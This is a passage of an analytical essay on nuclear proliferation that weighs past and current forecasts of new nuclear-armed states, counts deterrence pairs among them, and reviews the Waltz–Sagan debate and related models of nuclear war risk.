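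Pelopidas's evidence that forecasters were biased is stronger than his explanation that the metaphor of "proliferation" misled them. He says the strategist Albert Wohlstetter first applied the word to nuclear weapons in April 1961, but forecasters were already overestimating their spread in 1957. Pelopidas acknowledges that the metaphor is not the only source of the problem. His figures also don't make new nuclear-armed states improbable, since ten states got the bomb and 28 failed, a success rate of about one in four.

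### A test over 25 years

Old predictions that historians pick out are a poor sample, because the alarming ones are the most memorable. Tetlock and colleagues ran a fairer test. They asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 to give probabilities for a fixed list of candidates over the next 5, 10 and 25 years, and checked the answers once the periods had ended. Four of the 1988 group and 11 of the 1997 group were specialists in nuclear weapons or their spread. The others were well-educated generalists.

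Both groups forecast whether each of their 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons, with at least one verifiable test explosion as evidence. Together, the two groups answered 42 questions about the 25-year period. The answer turned out to be yes for five of them, two each about Pakistan and North Korea and one about India, which only the 1988 group considered.

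Tetlock and colleagues mainly used the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the result. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. The table compares the participants with two simple rules. One always predicts no change. The other assigns every candidate a probability equal to the share of candidates that went on to declare and test, which nobody could have known in advance.

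| Period | Share that declared and tested | Specialists | Generalists | Always "no change" | Always the true share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 years | 10% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 25 years | 12% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The specialists did no better than the simple rules over five years but clearly beat them over longer periods. For the 25-year questions, they gave an average probability of 72% to the candidates that did declare and test, and 9% to those that did not. The generalists gave 52% and 13%. When the specialists put the chance of an event above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists. On separate questions about changes to national borders, specialists in that subject had no advantage.

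Both groups still overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons over 25 years, the specialists by about 4 percentage points per candidate and the generalists by about 6. Across the 21 candidates, the specialists expected a little under one nuclear-armed state too many, whereas Kennedy's figure for 1975 was at least nine too high.

Tetlock and his co-authors also checked how much the result depended on luck by treating some near misses as if they had happened. They and their colleagues thought only Iran had come reasonably close to acquiring nuclear weapons. If Iran had acquired them between 2008 and 2022, the specialists' lead over the generalists would have grown slightly, from 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. In a more extreme scenario where Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya also acquired them, everyone's scores became much worse and the lead shrank to 0.36.

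The Iran case also affects the overestimate. Both groups considered Iran, so a different decision by that one country could have raised the number of positive answers over 25 years from five to seven, or about 17% of the questions. The specialists' average forecast was about 16%, which would then have been almost exactly right rather than too pessimistic.

This sensitivity comes from the small sample. Tetlock and colleagues compare scores across 126 combinations of candidate and period, but these are not independent tests, and only ten were positive, all from India, Pakistan and North Korea. The study also had few specialists, and participants had only about a minute for each country.

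The probability scale was also coarse, with steps of 10 percentage points, and participants were instructed to round down to zero if a chance seemed closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero. The rounding hardly affects the Brier score, but it hides whether someone thought a country had a 4% chance or almost none. That difference matters for an estimate of the total, because twenty countries with a 4% chance each would add 0.8 to the expected number of nuclear-armed states.

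The wording of the question also makes the study better evidence about predicting tests and declarations than about predicting possession. India probably had usable weapons by 1988 and Pakistan had them by 1997, so two of the five positive answers concern states that revealed arsenals they already had. South Africa was also on the 1988 list, but because it kept its weapons secret, a forecast of zero earned a perfect score.

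Even so, the study by Tetlock and colleagues is the best available evidence that knowledge of particular countries helps forecasters. It quotes a forecaster who wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons the next year, and North Korea did so nine years after the forecast. The study also found that the average of many people's forecasts was usually better than a typical individual's, with the largest gains on 25-year forecasts.

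### What forecasters expect now

Metaculus, a website where members of the public post probabilities, combines such forecasts on several questions about the number of nuclear-armed states. The table gives readings from November 2025, on the page for NMorrison (2023), in *Will a new nuclear-armed state emerge before 2030?*, and from 5 June 2026, on the page for Metaculus' *10 or More Nuclear-Armed States by 2035?*

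| Outcome | November 2025 | 5 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A new nuclear-armed state before 2030 | 55% (61 forecasters) | 55% (63 forecasters) |
| Ten or more at any time before 2035 | 80% (66 forecasters) | 80% (74 forecasters) |
| Exactly nine in 2030 | 50% (42 forecasters) | 50% (47 forecasters) |
| Exactly ten in 2030 | 31% | 33% |
| Exactly eleven in 2030 | 9% | 5% |

These figures agree only roughly. In June the forecasters gave a 50% chance to there being nine nuclear-armed states in 2030 and 1% to there being eight, which leaves at most 49% for ten or more, but they also gave a 55% chance that a new one would appear before then. Both could be right if one state armed and another disarmed, but in November Metaculus forecasters gave only a 1% chance that any existing nuclear-armed state would give up its weapons before 2035. The gap more likely arises because different people answered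 each question, or because they had different ideas of what would count.

What counts could easily decide the result, for example if Iran assembled a bomb without testing it. Metaculus uses "nuclear-armed state" in two of the questions and "nuclear weapon states" in the one about 2030, but the forecasters evidently have possession in mind there too, since the treaty's definition would give five.

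The forecasts also imply a much faster pace of proliferation than in the past. If the risk is spread evenly over each period, the June figures imply that the chance of a tenth state is about 20% a year until 2030 and 15% a year from then until 2035. The average rate since 1945 gives about 9% a year. That is the highest rate among the statistical models compared earlier, but even it would put the chance of a tenth state before 2035 at 57%, compared with the forecasters' 80%.

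Some of the forecasts may be out of date. The estimated chance of a new nuclear-armed state before 2030 was 55% in both readings, which were taken seven months apart. If the yearly risk had not changed, the estimate should have fallen to about 50%. Forecasters may have thought that the attacks on Iran in early 2026 raised the risk just enough to make up the difference. But only two people joined the question in that time, so it may also be that few of the others revised their answers.

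Surveys of people who work on international affairs also show that many expect more countries to get nuclear weapons. In one by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, 72.8% of respondents expected Iran to get them within ten years, 41.6% Saudi Arabia and just over 40% South Korea, according to Malay Mail's *A brightly glowing future?* (2025). Aylward, Engelke and colleagues write in *Welcome to 2035* that the Council carried out the survey in late November and early December 2024, before Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

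These percentages are shares of respondents, not probabilities. If every respondent had thought Iran 55% likely to get the bomb, all of them might have named it. The answers do show how much proliferation people expected. Respondents named an average of about one and a half new nuclear-armed states among these three countries alone.

The respondents were strategists and foresight professionals, and few of them may have specialised in nuclear weapons. The Atlantic Council repeated the survey in the fall of 2025. *Welcome to 2036* (2026) reports that about half of those respondents were American and roughly three-quarters were over 50. Anyone can forecast on Metaculus. In the study by Tetlock and colleagues, generalists overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons more than specialists did, which is a reason to think both sets of figures are somewhat high.

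How far to lower today's forecasts depends on why the old ones failed. If forecasters mainly confused ability with intent, the same mistake could be inflating today's figures, and an 80% chance of a tenth state before 2035 is probably too high. If the Non-Proliferation Treaty and American security guarantees kept the number down, the old errors give less reason to lower today's forecasts, because both are weaker now. Public statements by politicians in Saudi Arabia and South Korea also make the intentions of some candidates less uncertain than Sweden's or Australia's were in 1963.

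## From states to pairs

If a tenth state acquires nuclear weapons, it will have to deal with nine others that already have them. To count the relationships among any number of states, imagine all their leaders in one room, each shaking hands once with every other. With n leaders, each shakes n − 1 hands. Adding these up gives n(n − 1), but that counts every handshake twice, once for each person. The number of pairs is half of it:

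pairs = n(n − 1)/2

Nine states therefore make 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 pairs. To count groups of three, add each of the other n − 2 states in turn to each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs. This counts every group three times, once for each pair inside it, so dividing by three gives n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 groups.

| Nuclear-armed states | Possible pairs | Pairs the next entrant would add | Possible groups of three |
|---|---|---|---|
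| 5 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 9 | 36 | 9 | 84 |
| 10 | 45 | 10 | 120 |
| 12 | 66 | 12 | 220 |

When a new state joins n nuclear-armed states, it forms a pair with each of them, adding n pairs. It also forms a group of three with each existing pair, so a tenth state would add 36 such groups. When the number of states rose from five to nine, an increase of 80%, the number of pairs became 3.6 times as large and the number of groups of three 8.4 times as large. South Africa's disarmament reduced the count from nine to eight and removed eight pairs.

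### More pairs as a reason for optimism

In an influential early use of this formula in international relations, *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, Deutsch and Singer (1964) compared a bipolar world, dominated by two great powers, with a multipolar one, which has several. Perhaps surprisingly, they expected wars to become rarer and less intense as the number of independent powers grew.

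They had two main reasons. First, with more pairs, a state's opponent on one issue is more often its partner on another, so the world is less likely to split into two permanently hostile camps. Second, the more states there are, the smaller the share of its external attention each can give to any other. Reading notes on the article, *deutsch and singer multiple power* (2008), quote the argument that a state may need to give a rival "some minimum percentage" of that attention before it moves towards armed conflict.

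If each state divided its attention equally among the others, each of them would receive 25% of it with five states and 12.5% with nine. If conflict required 20%, every pair would be dangerous with five states and none would be with nine. Suppose instead that there is no threshold and the danger in each pair is proportional to the attention its members pay each other. Total danger is then proportional to the number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2, multiplied by the share of attention, 1/(n − 1), which equals n/2. Between five states and nine, it would rise by 80%, as the number of states does, although the number of pairs rises by 260%.

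States do not divide their attention equally, though. Pakistan does not pay less attention to India because France exists. Deutsch and Singer were also counting independent powers of any kind, not nuclear arsenals, and they note in a footnote that their argument leaves out radical changes in the quantity or effectiveness of weapons. They did not recommend more nuclear-armed states. According to the reading notes, they thought that even multipolar systems would destroy themselves in the long run, and that a more multipolar world might gain time if the spread of nuclear weapons could be slowed or controlled.

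The political scientist Kenneth Waltz took the opposite view in the same year. Wayman's *Bipolarity and War* recounts that Waltz thought two superpowers were safer than many powers because each could retaliate after a nuclear attack, which deterred the other. Each was also strong enough to restrain its own allies, as the United States restrained Britain and France when they seized the Suez Canal in 1956. Waltz accepted that more powers would divide a state's attention, but he expected a distracted government to miscalculate more often.

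Wayman tested both views against the record of major powers from 1816 to 1965 and found some support for each. He treated the distribution of power separately from the pattern of alliances. In the twentieth century, wars were smaller when two states held most of the power, as Waltz would expect. But wars in that century were more likely when alliances split the powers into two camps, as Deutsch and Singer would expect. The result for alliances did not hold in the nineteenth century, and the evidence is correlational.

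Wayman also proposes that the chance of war depends on the number of pairs whose hostility exceeds some critical level. This seems a better starting point than the total number of pairs, since the United States and the United Kingdom both have nuclear weapons but neither plans for a nuclear war with the other.

### Which pairs deter each other

A deterrence pair consists of two states, at least one of which plans its nuclear forces to deter the other. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research organisation, identified such pairs during Donald Trump's first term. In *Technology, Doctrine, and the Risk of Nuclear War*, he places the most important ones in two triangles.

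In the triangle of the United States, Russia and China, each state seeks to deter the other two. Acton calls the deterrence between Russia and China largely "recessed", meaning that it stays in the background while the two governments cooperate. In the triangle of China, India and Pakistan, India and China deter each other, as do India and Pakistan. China and Pakistan are friendly, so they are not a deterrence pair. The two triangles together contain five deterrence pairs.

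Acton adds that the United Kingdom, France and North Korea also have deterrence relations with other nuclear-armed states. North Korea's main opponent is the United States, and the main opponent of the two European states is Russia. Counting one pair for each of these three states brings the total to eight.

| Deterrence pair | Developments by 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States and Russia | New START, the treaty limiting their forces, expired in February 2026 |
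| United States and China | SIPRI's estimate of China's arsenal rose from about 500 warheads in 2024 to 620 in January 2026 |
| Russia and China (recessed) | The two have drawn closer, including on nuclear matters |
| China and India | Both arsenals are growing |
| India and Pakistan | The two fought a four-day conflict in May 2025 |
| United States and North Korea | North Korea has an estimated 60 warheads and material for more |
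| Russia and the United Kingdom | Russia has made nuclear threats during its war in Ukraine |
| Russia and France | France has offered to discuss protecting its European allies |

The eight deterrence pairs are 22% of the 36 possible pairs. Another eight pairs consist of Israel and each of the other nuclear-armed states. Acton leaves these out because, in his view, Israel keeps its weapons only as a hedge, in case it loses its conventional military superiority or another state in the Middle East acquires nuclear weapons. Five more pairs have formal defence commitments to each other: the three among the United States, the United Kingdom and France, and North Korea's with China and with Russia. China and Pakistan have no such treaty, but Acton notes in an earlier draft that China gave Pakistan highly enriched uranium and a weapon design in 1982. The other 14 pairs, such as France and India,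 mostly have little reason to fight a nuclear war.

The biggest change since Acton wrote is in China, whose arsenal he described as growing slowly, if at all. According to *Strategic stability in a new era* (2025), the US Department of Defense expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. This growth makes several existing deterrence pairs more important but does not add a new pair. The case for treating the Russian-Chinese relationship as recessed also looks stronger, since the two governments now cooperate more closely.

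The total depends on how a pair is defined. Roberts (2000), in *Nuclear Multipolarity and Stability*, wrote that Pakistan was focused on India but India was focused on China. Chinese officials long denied, even in private, that India's weapons affected their plans. When a Chinese general publicly acknowledged mutual deterrence in 2012, Acton considered it unusual and perhaps unprecedented. A definition that required both states to plan against each other might have excluded China and India in 2000. The definition used here includes them because India's planning is enough.

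Under the same definition, the number of deterrence pairs has followed the formula only loosely in the past. By 1969, when Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border, the first five nuclear-armed states had about five deterrence pairs. The Soviet Union was in four, with the United States, the United Kingdom, France and China, and the fifth was between the United States and China. The four later entrants that are still nuclear-armed added 26 possible pairs but only three deterrence pairs: India with China, Pakistan with India, and North Korea with the United States. The number of deterrence pairs therefore rose from about five to eight, or by 60%, while the number of states rose by 80%.

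### How one pair disturbs another

The eight deterrence pairs are hard to study separately because a weapon that a state builds against one rival can usually threaten another. Acton calls the result a "trilemma", in which one state takes a step against a second and a third responds as if the step were aimed at it.

*A Nuclear World Transformed* (Miller, 2020) gives the example of THAAD, a missile defence system that the United States decided to station in South Korea because North Korean missiles can reach the country. THAAD uses a powerful radar to guide interceptors, which try to shoot down incoming missiles. American officials saw it as a limited, regional defence that had nothing to do with China.

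China objected because the radar, as the Chinese arms control expert Li Bin explained, could collect data on Chinese nuclear warheads that the United States could not get from other sources. With better data, American defences might pick out real warheads and intercept them. China has far fewer warheads than the United States and needs enough of them to survive a first strike and then get past any defences. China pressed South Korea to reverse the decision. A step in the American-North Korean pair had damaged relations between the United States and China and given China a reason to build more missiles.

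A Chinese build-up could then affect states outside the Korean dispute. India plans against China, so it might expand its own forces, and Pakistan might respond to India. Miller expects consequences of this kind if China reacts strongly, but he doesn't show that the whole chain has occurred. China's arsenal has grown quickly since he wrote, and missile defence is only one possible reason. *Strategic stability in a new era* lists three explanations scholars have offered. The first is that China is responding to American military advances, and only this one fits the trilemma. The others are that Xi Jinping sees a large arsenal as a symbol of national power, and that China wants to be able to coerce others or fight a nuclear war, perhaps over Taiwan.

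China's suspicion was also partly justified. Miller points out that the Trump administration's 2019 missile defence review openly included dealing with challenges from Russia and China among its purposes. A trilemma is easiest to defuse when the third state is not a target, because the builder can then offer proof, such as limits on a radar's position or a missile's range. This is harder when the builder wants to keep the option of using the system against both rivals.

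This kind of disturbance is most likely where one state has two rivals. Only 11 of the 84 possible groups of three states contain at least two of the eight deterrence pairs. One such group is the United States, North Korea and China, and another is India, China and Pakistan. The United States, Russia and China form the only group in which all three states deter each other.

Two states can agree to have equal arsenals, but a state in that group of three might want as many warheads as the other two combined, and no two of them can achieve this at once. In 2024 SIPRI put the military stockpiles at 3,708 warheads for the United States, 4,380 for Russia and about 500 for China. To match the other two combined, the United States would need 4,880. Russia would then need 5,380 to match the United States and China, which would raise the American requirement to 5,880. Both requirements would keep rising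 by 500 at each step even if China never built another warhead.

A state can deter an attack without this kind of parity if enough of its warheads would survive one, and China relied on a small force for decades. But *Strategic stability in a new era* cites the strategist Andrew Krepinevich, who argues that each of the three will want to be able to retaliate against both of the others after a first strike, which also takes a larger arsenal than facing one rival would. Zagare (2023) thinks deterrence theory, which was developed mainly for pairs of states, needs adjusting now that the United States faces two dissatisfied nuclear powers, but that the existing theory still applies if those two powers act independently in separate disputes.

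A third state can also undo an agreement between two others. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty barred the United States and Russia from deploying land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. China was not a party and built many such missiles. The United States left the treaty in August 2019, and Russia announced it would withdraw too. Each accused the other of cheating, but Miller thinks both had also come to see the treaty as a handicap because of China.

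### A new deterrence pair without a new nuclear-armed state

Israel and Pakistan have both had nuclear weapons since about 1990, yet Acton found little evidence that either was trying to deter the other, partly because neither seemed to have a missile or aircraft that could reach the other. He thought this might reflect deliberate restraint.

Longer-range missiles could change this. Pakistan was developing the Shaheen III, with a claimed range of 2,750 kilometres, enough to reach Israel from western Pakistan. Israel was reportedly developing the Jericho III, with a range of 4,000 kilometres. Acton thinks Pakistan may only want to reach all of India, and Israel all of Iran. But each would still be within range of the other, and neither could be sure the other's missiles were meant for someone else.

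He expects such a relationship to be especially tense, because it would be the first deterrence pair in which one state does not recognise the other's right to exist. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, believed a fake news story about an Israeli nuclear threat and replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Acton suggests that the two governments could in theory reassure each other about the range and deployment of their missiles, but he thinks the politics would make this extremely difficult, particularly for Pakistan.

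A defence pact has since given Pakistan a more direct interest in the Middle East. On 17 September 2025 Saudi Arabia and Pakistan agreed to treat aggression against either as aggression against both. Israel had bombed a meeting of Hamas leaders in Qatar eight days earlier, so many observers wondered whether the pact was partly a warning to Israel, although the two governments had been discussing it for much longer. Their joint statement did not mention nuclear weapons. Asif, who was defence minister again, suggested in one interview that Pakistan's nuclear capabilities would be available to Saudi Arabia, but said in another that nuclear weapons were "not on the radar".

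Pakistan's pact with Saudi Arabia makes a confrontation between Israel and Pakistan easier to imagine, but it is not evidence that Pakistan has made nuclear plans against Israel, so the count of deterrence pairs should stay at eight for now. Israel and Pakistan are the obvious candidates for a ninth pair. Pakistan and the United States are another possibility. In December 2024 Jon Finer, then the US deputy national security adviser, said Pakistan was working on missiles that could eventually reach the United States. If both pairs formed, the number of deterrence pairs would rise from eight to ten while the number of nuclear-armed states stayed at nine.

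### Routes to war through allies

The pair formula counts only states with their own nuclear weapons, but a war between two of them could begin with an attack on a country that has none. This is a risk of extended deterrence. For example, Japan has no nuclear weapons, so it forms no pair with China, but a war between Japan and China could bring in the United States and become a war between two nuclear-armed states.

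Roberts recalls that Cold War strategists feared "catalytic wars", which begin among the superpowers' allies and then draw in the superpowers. If a state protects m allies against one rival, a war between the state and its rival can begin in m + 1 relationships, the state's own with the rival and one for each ally, but the formula counts only one pair whatever the value of m.

NATO shows how large the difference can be. After Sweden joined in 2024, the alliance had 32 members, 29 of which had no nuclear weapons of their own. A conflict between Russia and any of those 29 could, in principle, draw in the United States. The 29 routes are not equally dangerous, since a conflict is much more likely to start with Estonia than with Portugal. But adding Finland and Sweden, and Finland's long border with Russia, did not change the number of nuclear-armed states or the number of pairs.

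The number of routes also doesn't measure how often anyone would take them. Guarantees exist to prevent attacks, and a protector can restrain its ally. Wayman argues that this restraint depends on how much the protector needs the ally. A self-sufficient superpower can leave a reckless ally isolated until it backs down. In 1914 Germany felt surrounded, and Austria-Hungary was its only great-power ally in Europe. Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia, and the dispute grew into the First World War.

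Korea again shows how the formula can leave out part of the danger. Miller describes four nuclear-armed states with a direct stake in Northeast Asia: the United States, China, Russia and North Korea. Together they make six pairs. Japan and South Korea are in none of these pairs, although a clash between North and South Korea is one of the most likely ways a regional war could start. China also directed most of its anger over THAAD at South Korea.

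Extended deterrence can also affect the number of nuclear-armed states. Krepinevich expects American guarantees to become less believable when the United States has to deter both Russia and China, which could lead some allies to build nuclear weapons. If South Korea did so, it would become the tenth nuclear-armed state and add nine possible pairs. Some of the danger already exists, because a conflict between South Korea and North Korea could lead to nuclear war today.

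### The formula as an upper bound

A group of n nuclear-armed states can have at most n(n − 1)/2 bilateral links, one for each pair. The number of deterrence pairs would equal this maximum only if, in every pair, at least one state made nuclear plans against the other. The maximum leaves out routes to war through allies, so it isn't an upper bound on the number of ways a nuclear war could start.

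Alliances keep the number of deterrence pairs below that limit. If nine states split into hostile blocs of five and four, and each state deterred only those in the other bloc, there would be 5 × 4 = 20 pairs. With two nearly equal blocs, the number of pairs would still grow with the square of n, but about half as fast. It would grow much more slowly if each new state had one main rival, which is close to what has happened since the 1960s. The last column of the table starts from today's eight deterrence pairs.

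| Nuclear-armed states | All possible pairs | Deterrence pairs with two equal or nearly equal hostile blocs | Deterrence pairs if each new state adds one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 36 | 20 | 8 |
| 10 | 45 | 25 | 9 |
| 12 | 66 | 36 | 11 |

Going from nine nuclear-armed states to twelve would raise the number of possible pairs by 83%, but the number of deterrence pairs by only 38% if each new state added one. Which states acquire nuclear weapons matters at least as much as how many do. A nuclear-armed Iran would probably form deterrence pairs with both Israel and the United States, raising the total by 25%, from eight to ten. As the tenth nuclear-armed state, it would also raise the number of possible pairs by 25%, from 36 to 45. A nuclear-armed Poland would probably add only one deterrence pair, with Russia, for a rise of 12.5%.

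The number of pairs that might fight a nuclear war grows most slowly when new nuclear-armed states have few enemies, belong to an existing alliance, or have only short-range weapons. The limit on range may be temporary. North Korea's first missiles could threaten only its region, but it has since tested some with the range to reach the United States.

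## Whether another nuclear-armed state makes nuclear use more likely

A tenth nuclear-armed state would create nine new pairs of nuclear-armed states, but whether that makes nuclear use more likely depends on how governments behave once they or their rivals have the weapons. Knopf (2002), in *Recasting the Proliferation Optimism-Pessimism Debate*, describes two camps among scholars. Proliferation optimists see virtually no risk that the spread of nuclear weapons would lead to their use, and think the weapons also prevent large conventional wars. Proliferation pessimists agree that no government wants a nuclear war, but think some government may cause one anyway.

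### Waltz's argument for slow spread

Kenneth Waltz, who had argued in 1964 that two superpowers are safer than many, also made the best-known case for optimism about the spread of nuclear weapons, in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981). He reasons that governments start wars when they think they can gain something with bearable losses. Before a conventional war, those losses are easy to underestimate. Britain and France blundered into the Crimean War in the 1850s expecting an easy victory, and Japan attacked the United States in 1941 hoping that a series of unlikely events would go its way. Nuclear weapons make the possible losses obvious, because a leader doesn't need to know whether two cities or ten would be destroyed to see that the losses would be too great.

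He argues that a small arsenal can therefore deter a large one, because an attacker would have to be sure of destroying every warhead. The defender is also usually more determined to keep its territory than the attacker is to take it. And a state that can punish any invader has less need to conquer land for protection, which removes a major cause of war.

Many objections concern the kind of state that might arm next. Waltz replies that unstable governments are the least likely to begin the long effort to build a bomb. He adds that rulers whom Westerners thought irrational, such as Idi Amin of Uganda and Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, became cautious when their power was at risk. Optimists also cite China. According to the political science website Good Authority, the Soviet Union and the United States both considered attacking China's nuclear programme because Mao Zedong seemed dangerous and fanatical,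 but Chinese foreign policy arguably became more cautious after it got the bomb. The change was not immediate, since China fought Soviet troops on their shared border five years after its first nuclear test.

Waltz's claim is narrower than it is often taken to be. He calls the slow spread of nuclear weapons fortunate, because rapid changes can unsettle international relations. He also accepts that someone may use a nuclear weapon one day, but he thinks use by a minor power would be unlikely to draw in the superpowers. One more nuclear-armed state could therefore make a world war less likely and a single nuclear explosion more likely, so a risk estimate has to specify which of the two it covers. Part of his confidence also came from the division of the world between two superpowers, which he expected to last but which ended ten years after he wrote.

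### Sagan's reply

Sagan's *More Will Be Worse*, a chapter revised from a 1994 article, is the standard answer to Waltz. Both men think deterrence between two states is stable only if neither attacks while the other is still building its arsenal, both have weapons that would survive a first strike, and neither arsenal is prone to accidental or unauthorised use. Waltz expects states to meet these conditions because they have strong reasons to. Sagan objects that governments act through large organisations, above all their armed forces. These organisations follow fixed routines, protect their own budgets and learn slowly, and without firm civilian control they can act against the national interest.

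An attack to stop a rival from arming looks safest before the rival has a bomb. Waltz thinks that even then it would seldom achieve much, because the victim can rebuild, and that it becomes far too risky once the rival might have a few warheads. Sagan responds with American records from the early 1950s, which show officers willing to attack a state that was already nuclear-armed, since the Soviet Union had tested a bomb in 1949. In August 1953 General Nathan Twining warned the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed forces, that waiting for the Soviet Union to build a large arsenal could be suicidal. The following year one of the Joint Chiefs' study groups favoured deliberately starting a war before that happened. President Eisenhower rejected the idea, partly because he could not see what the United States would do with a ruined and starving territory from the Elbe to Vladivostok.

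Sagan expects such advice to prevail more often where officers hold power, as they have for more than half of Pakistan's history. The attacks since 1981 don't fully fit either man's argument. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, and Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran, but no one has attacked a state known to have nuclear weapons in this way. This supports Waltz's distinction between states that might have a bomb and states that clearly do not. But elected civilians ordered all of these attacks, so civilian control does not reliably prevent preventive attacks, at least with conventional weapons.

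Waltz thinks any state can protect some of its warheads from a first strike because they are small enough to hide. A minor power might deploy ten real warheads and ten dummies. In 1962, even the American air force promised to destroy only 90% of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, and the remaining 10% could have destroyed several cities.

Sagan shows how routine can reveal hidden weapons. Soviet crews in Cuba arranged their air defences in the same pattern as at home, which helped American analysts find the missiles. In the early 1970s the Soviet navy sent unencrypted messages through a cable under the Sea of Okhotsk, and a sign on the beach marked its location for fishermen. An American submarine tapped the cable, and the US Navy used what it learned to follow Soviet missile submarines in the Pacific. China tested a bomb in 1964 but had no secure retaliatory force until the early 1980s.

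China's experience partly supports both sides. Its weapons were vulnerable for more than fifteen years, longer than Waltz's theory would suggest. Nobody attacked them, although the Soviet military prepared a possible strike in 1969. Sagan thinks Soviet leaders held back partly because the United States put its nuclear forces on alert, so fear of Chinese retaliation may not have been the only reason.

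His argument about accidents draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that serious accidents are inevitable over time in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody fully understands and whose processes leave little time to intervene. Nuclear forces on alert fit this description. On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the North American air defence command received a false report that a nuclear missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida, because a radar operator had loaded a test tape that simulated an attack. Officers at an air base in Montana had rigged their missiles so that they could launch them without authorisation.

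Safety measures can also create new dangers. The United States kept a bomber circling over its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland so the crew could report whether a loss of contact meant a Soviet attack. The bombers carried thermonuclear weapons, and in January 1968 one bomber crashed near the base. The crash did not cause a nuclear explosion, but if it had, the explosion would have looked like confirmation of an attack.

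Waltz asks why new nuclear-armed states should have more trouble than the old ones did. Sagan gives several reasons:

- **Cruder designs.** United Nations inspectors found after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq's bomb design was so unstable that a rifle bullet might have set it off.
- **Secrecy.** A hidden programme gets less outside scrutiny and cannot carry out the full tests that help engineers make a weapon safe.
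- **Short distances.** Neighbours have only minutes to judge whether a warning is real, whereas the first Soviet and American bombers would have taken hours to arrive.
- **Delegated authority.** Leaders who fear an attack on the capital may allow commanders to fire on their own judgement.
- **Political unrest.** Rival forces might fight at a weapons base, or troops might move warheads in haste.

Iraq shows how delegating launch authority could go wrong. In 1991 Saddam Hussein told officers in charge of chemical and biological missiles to fire at Israel if they believed Baghdad had come under nuclear attack. On 28 January the United States bombed an ammunition bunker near Basra, and the explosion was so large that the Soviet Union and Israel both asked Washington about it.

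Sagan's argument about accidents is his most persuasive, because it doesn't require any government to want a war. But most of his evidence is American near misses, which don't show how often such incidents would end in nuclear use. He also thinks small arsenals are safer if the warheads are in pieces and stored away from the missiles. A new nuclear-armed state's safety problems might therefore pose little danger until it deploys assembled weapons.

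Other critics question the theory behind Waltz's optimism. According to Avey's (2023) review of recent books on nuclear weapons, the theory implied that states nobody can conquer should feel secure, stop racing for arms and care less about allies and territory. The United States and the Soviet Union instead built tens of thousands of warheads, which Waltz blamed on "decades of fuzzy thinking". Sagan replies that if fuzzy thinking can lead a state to build too many weapons, it can also lead a state to build inadequate ones.

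Knopf doubts that the historical record can settle the debate unless several nuclear wars occur. He also warns that the better theory may not be the better guide to policy. If optimists correctly predicted peace for nine new nuclear-armed states and the tenth started a nuclear war, their theory would have a good record, but governments would have been wrong to act on it.

### When only one side has nuclear weapons

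In *An Assessment of the Merits of Selective Nuclear Proliferation*, Bueno de Mesquita and Riker (1982) turned part of the optimists' case into a formal model. They assume that a conflict between a nuclear-armed state and one without nuclear weapons may become nuclear, while a conflict between two nuclear-armed states is unlikely to, because each fears retaliation. In the model, as more states acquire nuclear weapons, the chance that a conflict between two states becomes nuclear first rises and then falls, reaching zero when every state has them.

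Counting pairs shows why. Bueno de Mesquita and Riker use a model of expected utility, so the following is only an illustration of their reasoning and not their own calculation. If k out of N states have nuclear weapons, each of the k forms a mixed pair with each of the N − k states that do not:

mixed pairs = k(N − k)

The table uses the 193 member states of the United Nations.

| Nuclear-armed states | Mixed pairs |
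|---|---|
| 1 | 192 |
| 5 | 940 |
| 9 | 1,656 |
| 10 | 1,830 |
| 96 or 97 | 9,312 |
| 184 | 1,656 |
| 193 | 0 |

A tenth nuclear-armed state would turn nine mixed pairs, in which only one state has nuclear weapons, into pairs in which both do. It would also create 183 new mixed pairs, for a net increase of 174. The number of mixed pairs would not fall below today's until 185 states had nuclear weapons. If every mixed pair were equally dangerous, the model would therefore be an argument against a tenth nuclear-armed state.

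The case for spreading nuclear weapons is stronger if only a few pairs of states matter. When only one of two isolated rivals has nuclear weapons, they form a mixed pair, which disappears once the other is armed too. Sagan notes that Bueno de Mesquita and Riker favour "selective" spread for this reason, to places where unarmed states face nuclear-armed adversaries. But the second state has to build its weapons first, and its rival has the strongest reason to attack during those years.

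The evidence for the model's assumptions is mixed. The only nuclear attacks, in 1945, were on a country that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Bunn reports that US agencies estimated a 50% chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if Ukraine's 2022 counteroffensive threatened Crimea, and Ukraine has no nuclear weapons either. But Bunn also cites President Kennedy's guess that the Cuban missile crisis had a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war, and both sides in that crisis were nuclear-armed. If Kennedy was even roughly right, the risk between two nuclear-armed states is well above zero.

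### Why the size of each change matters

A new nuclear-armed state adds a government that could start a nuclear war. It might also make the other nuclear-armed states more careful, because one more state could retaliate. In *Nuclear proliferation and the probability of nuclear war*, the economists Intriligator and Brito (1981) examined how the spread of nuclear weapons affects the chance of nuclear war. In *Proliferation and the Probability of War*, Brito and Intriligator (1996) warn that a model needs the size of each change as well as its direction.

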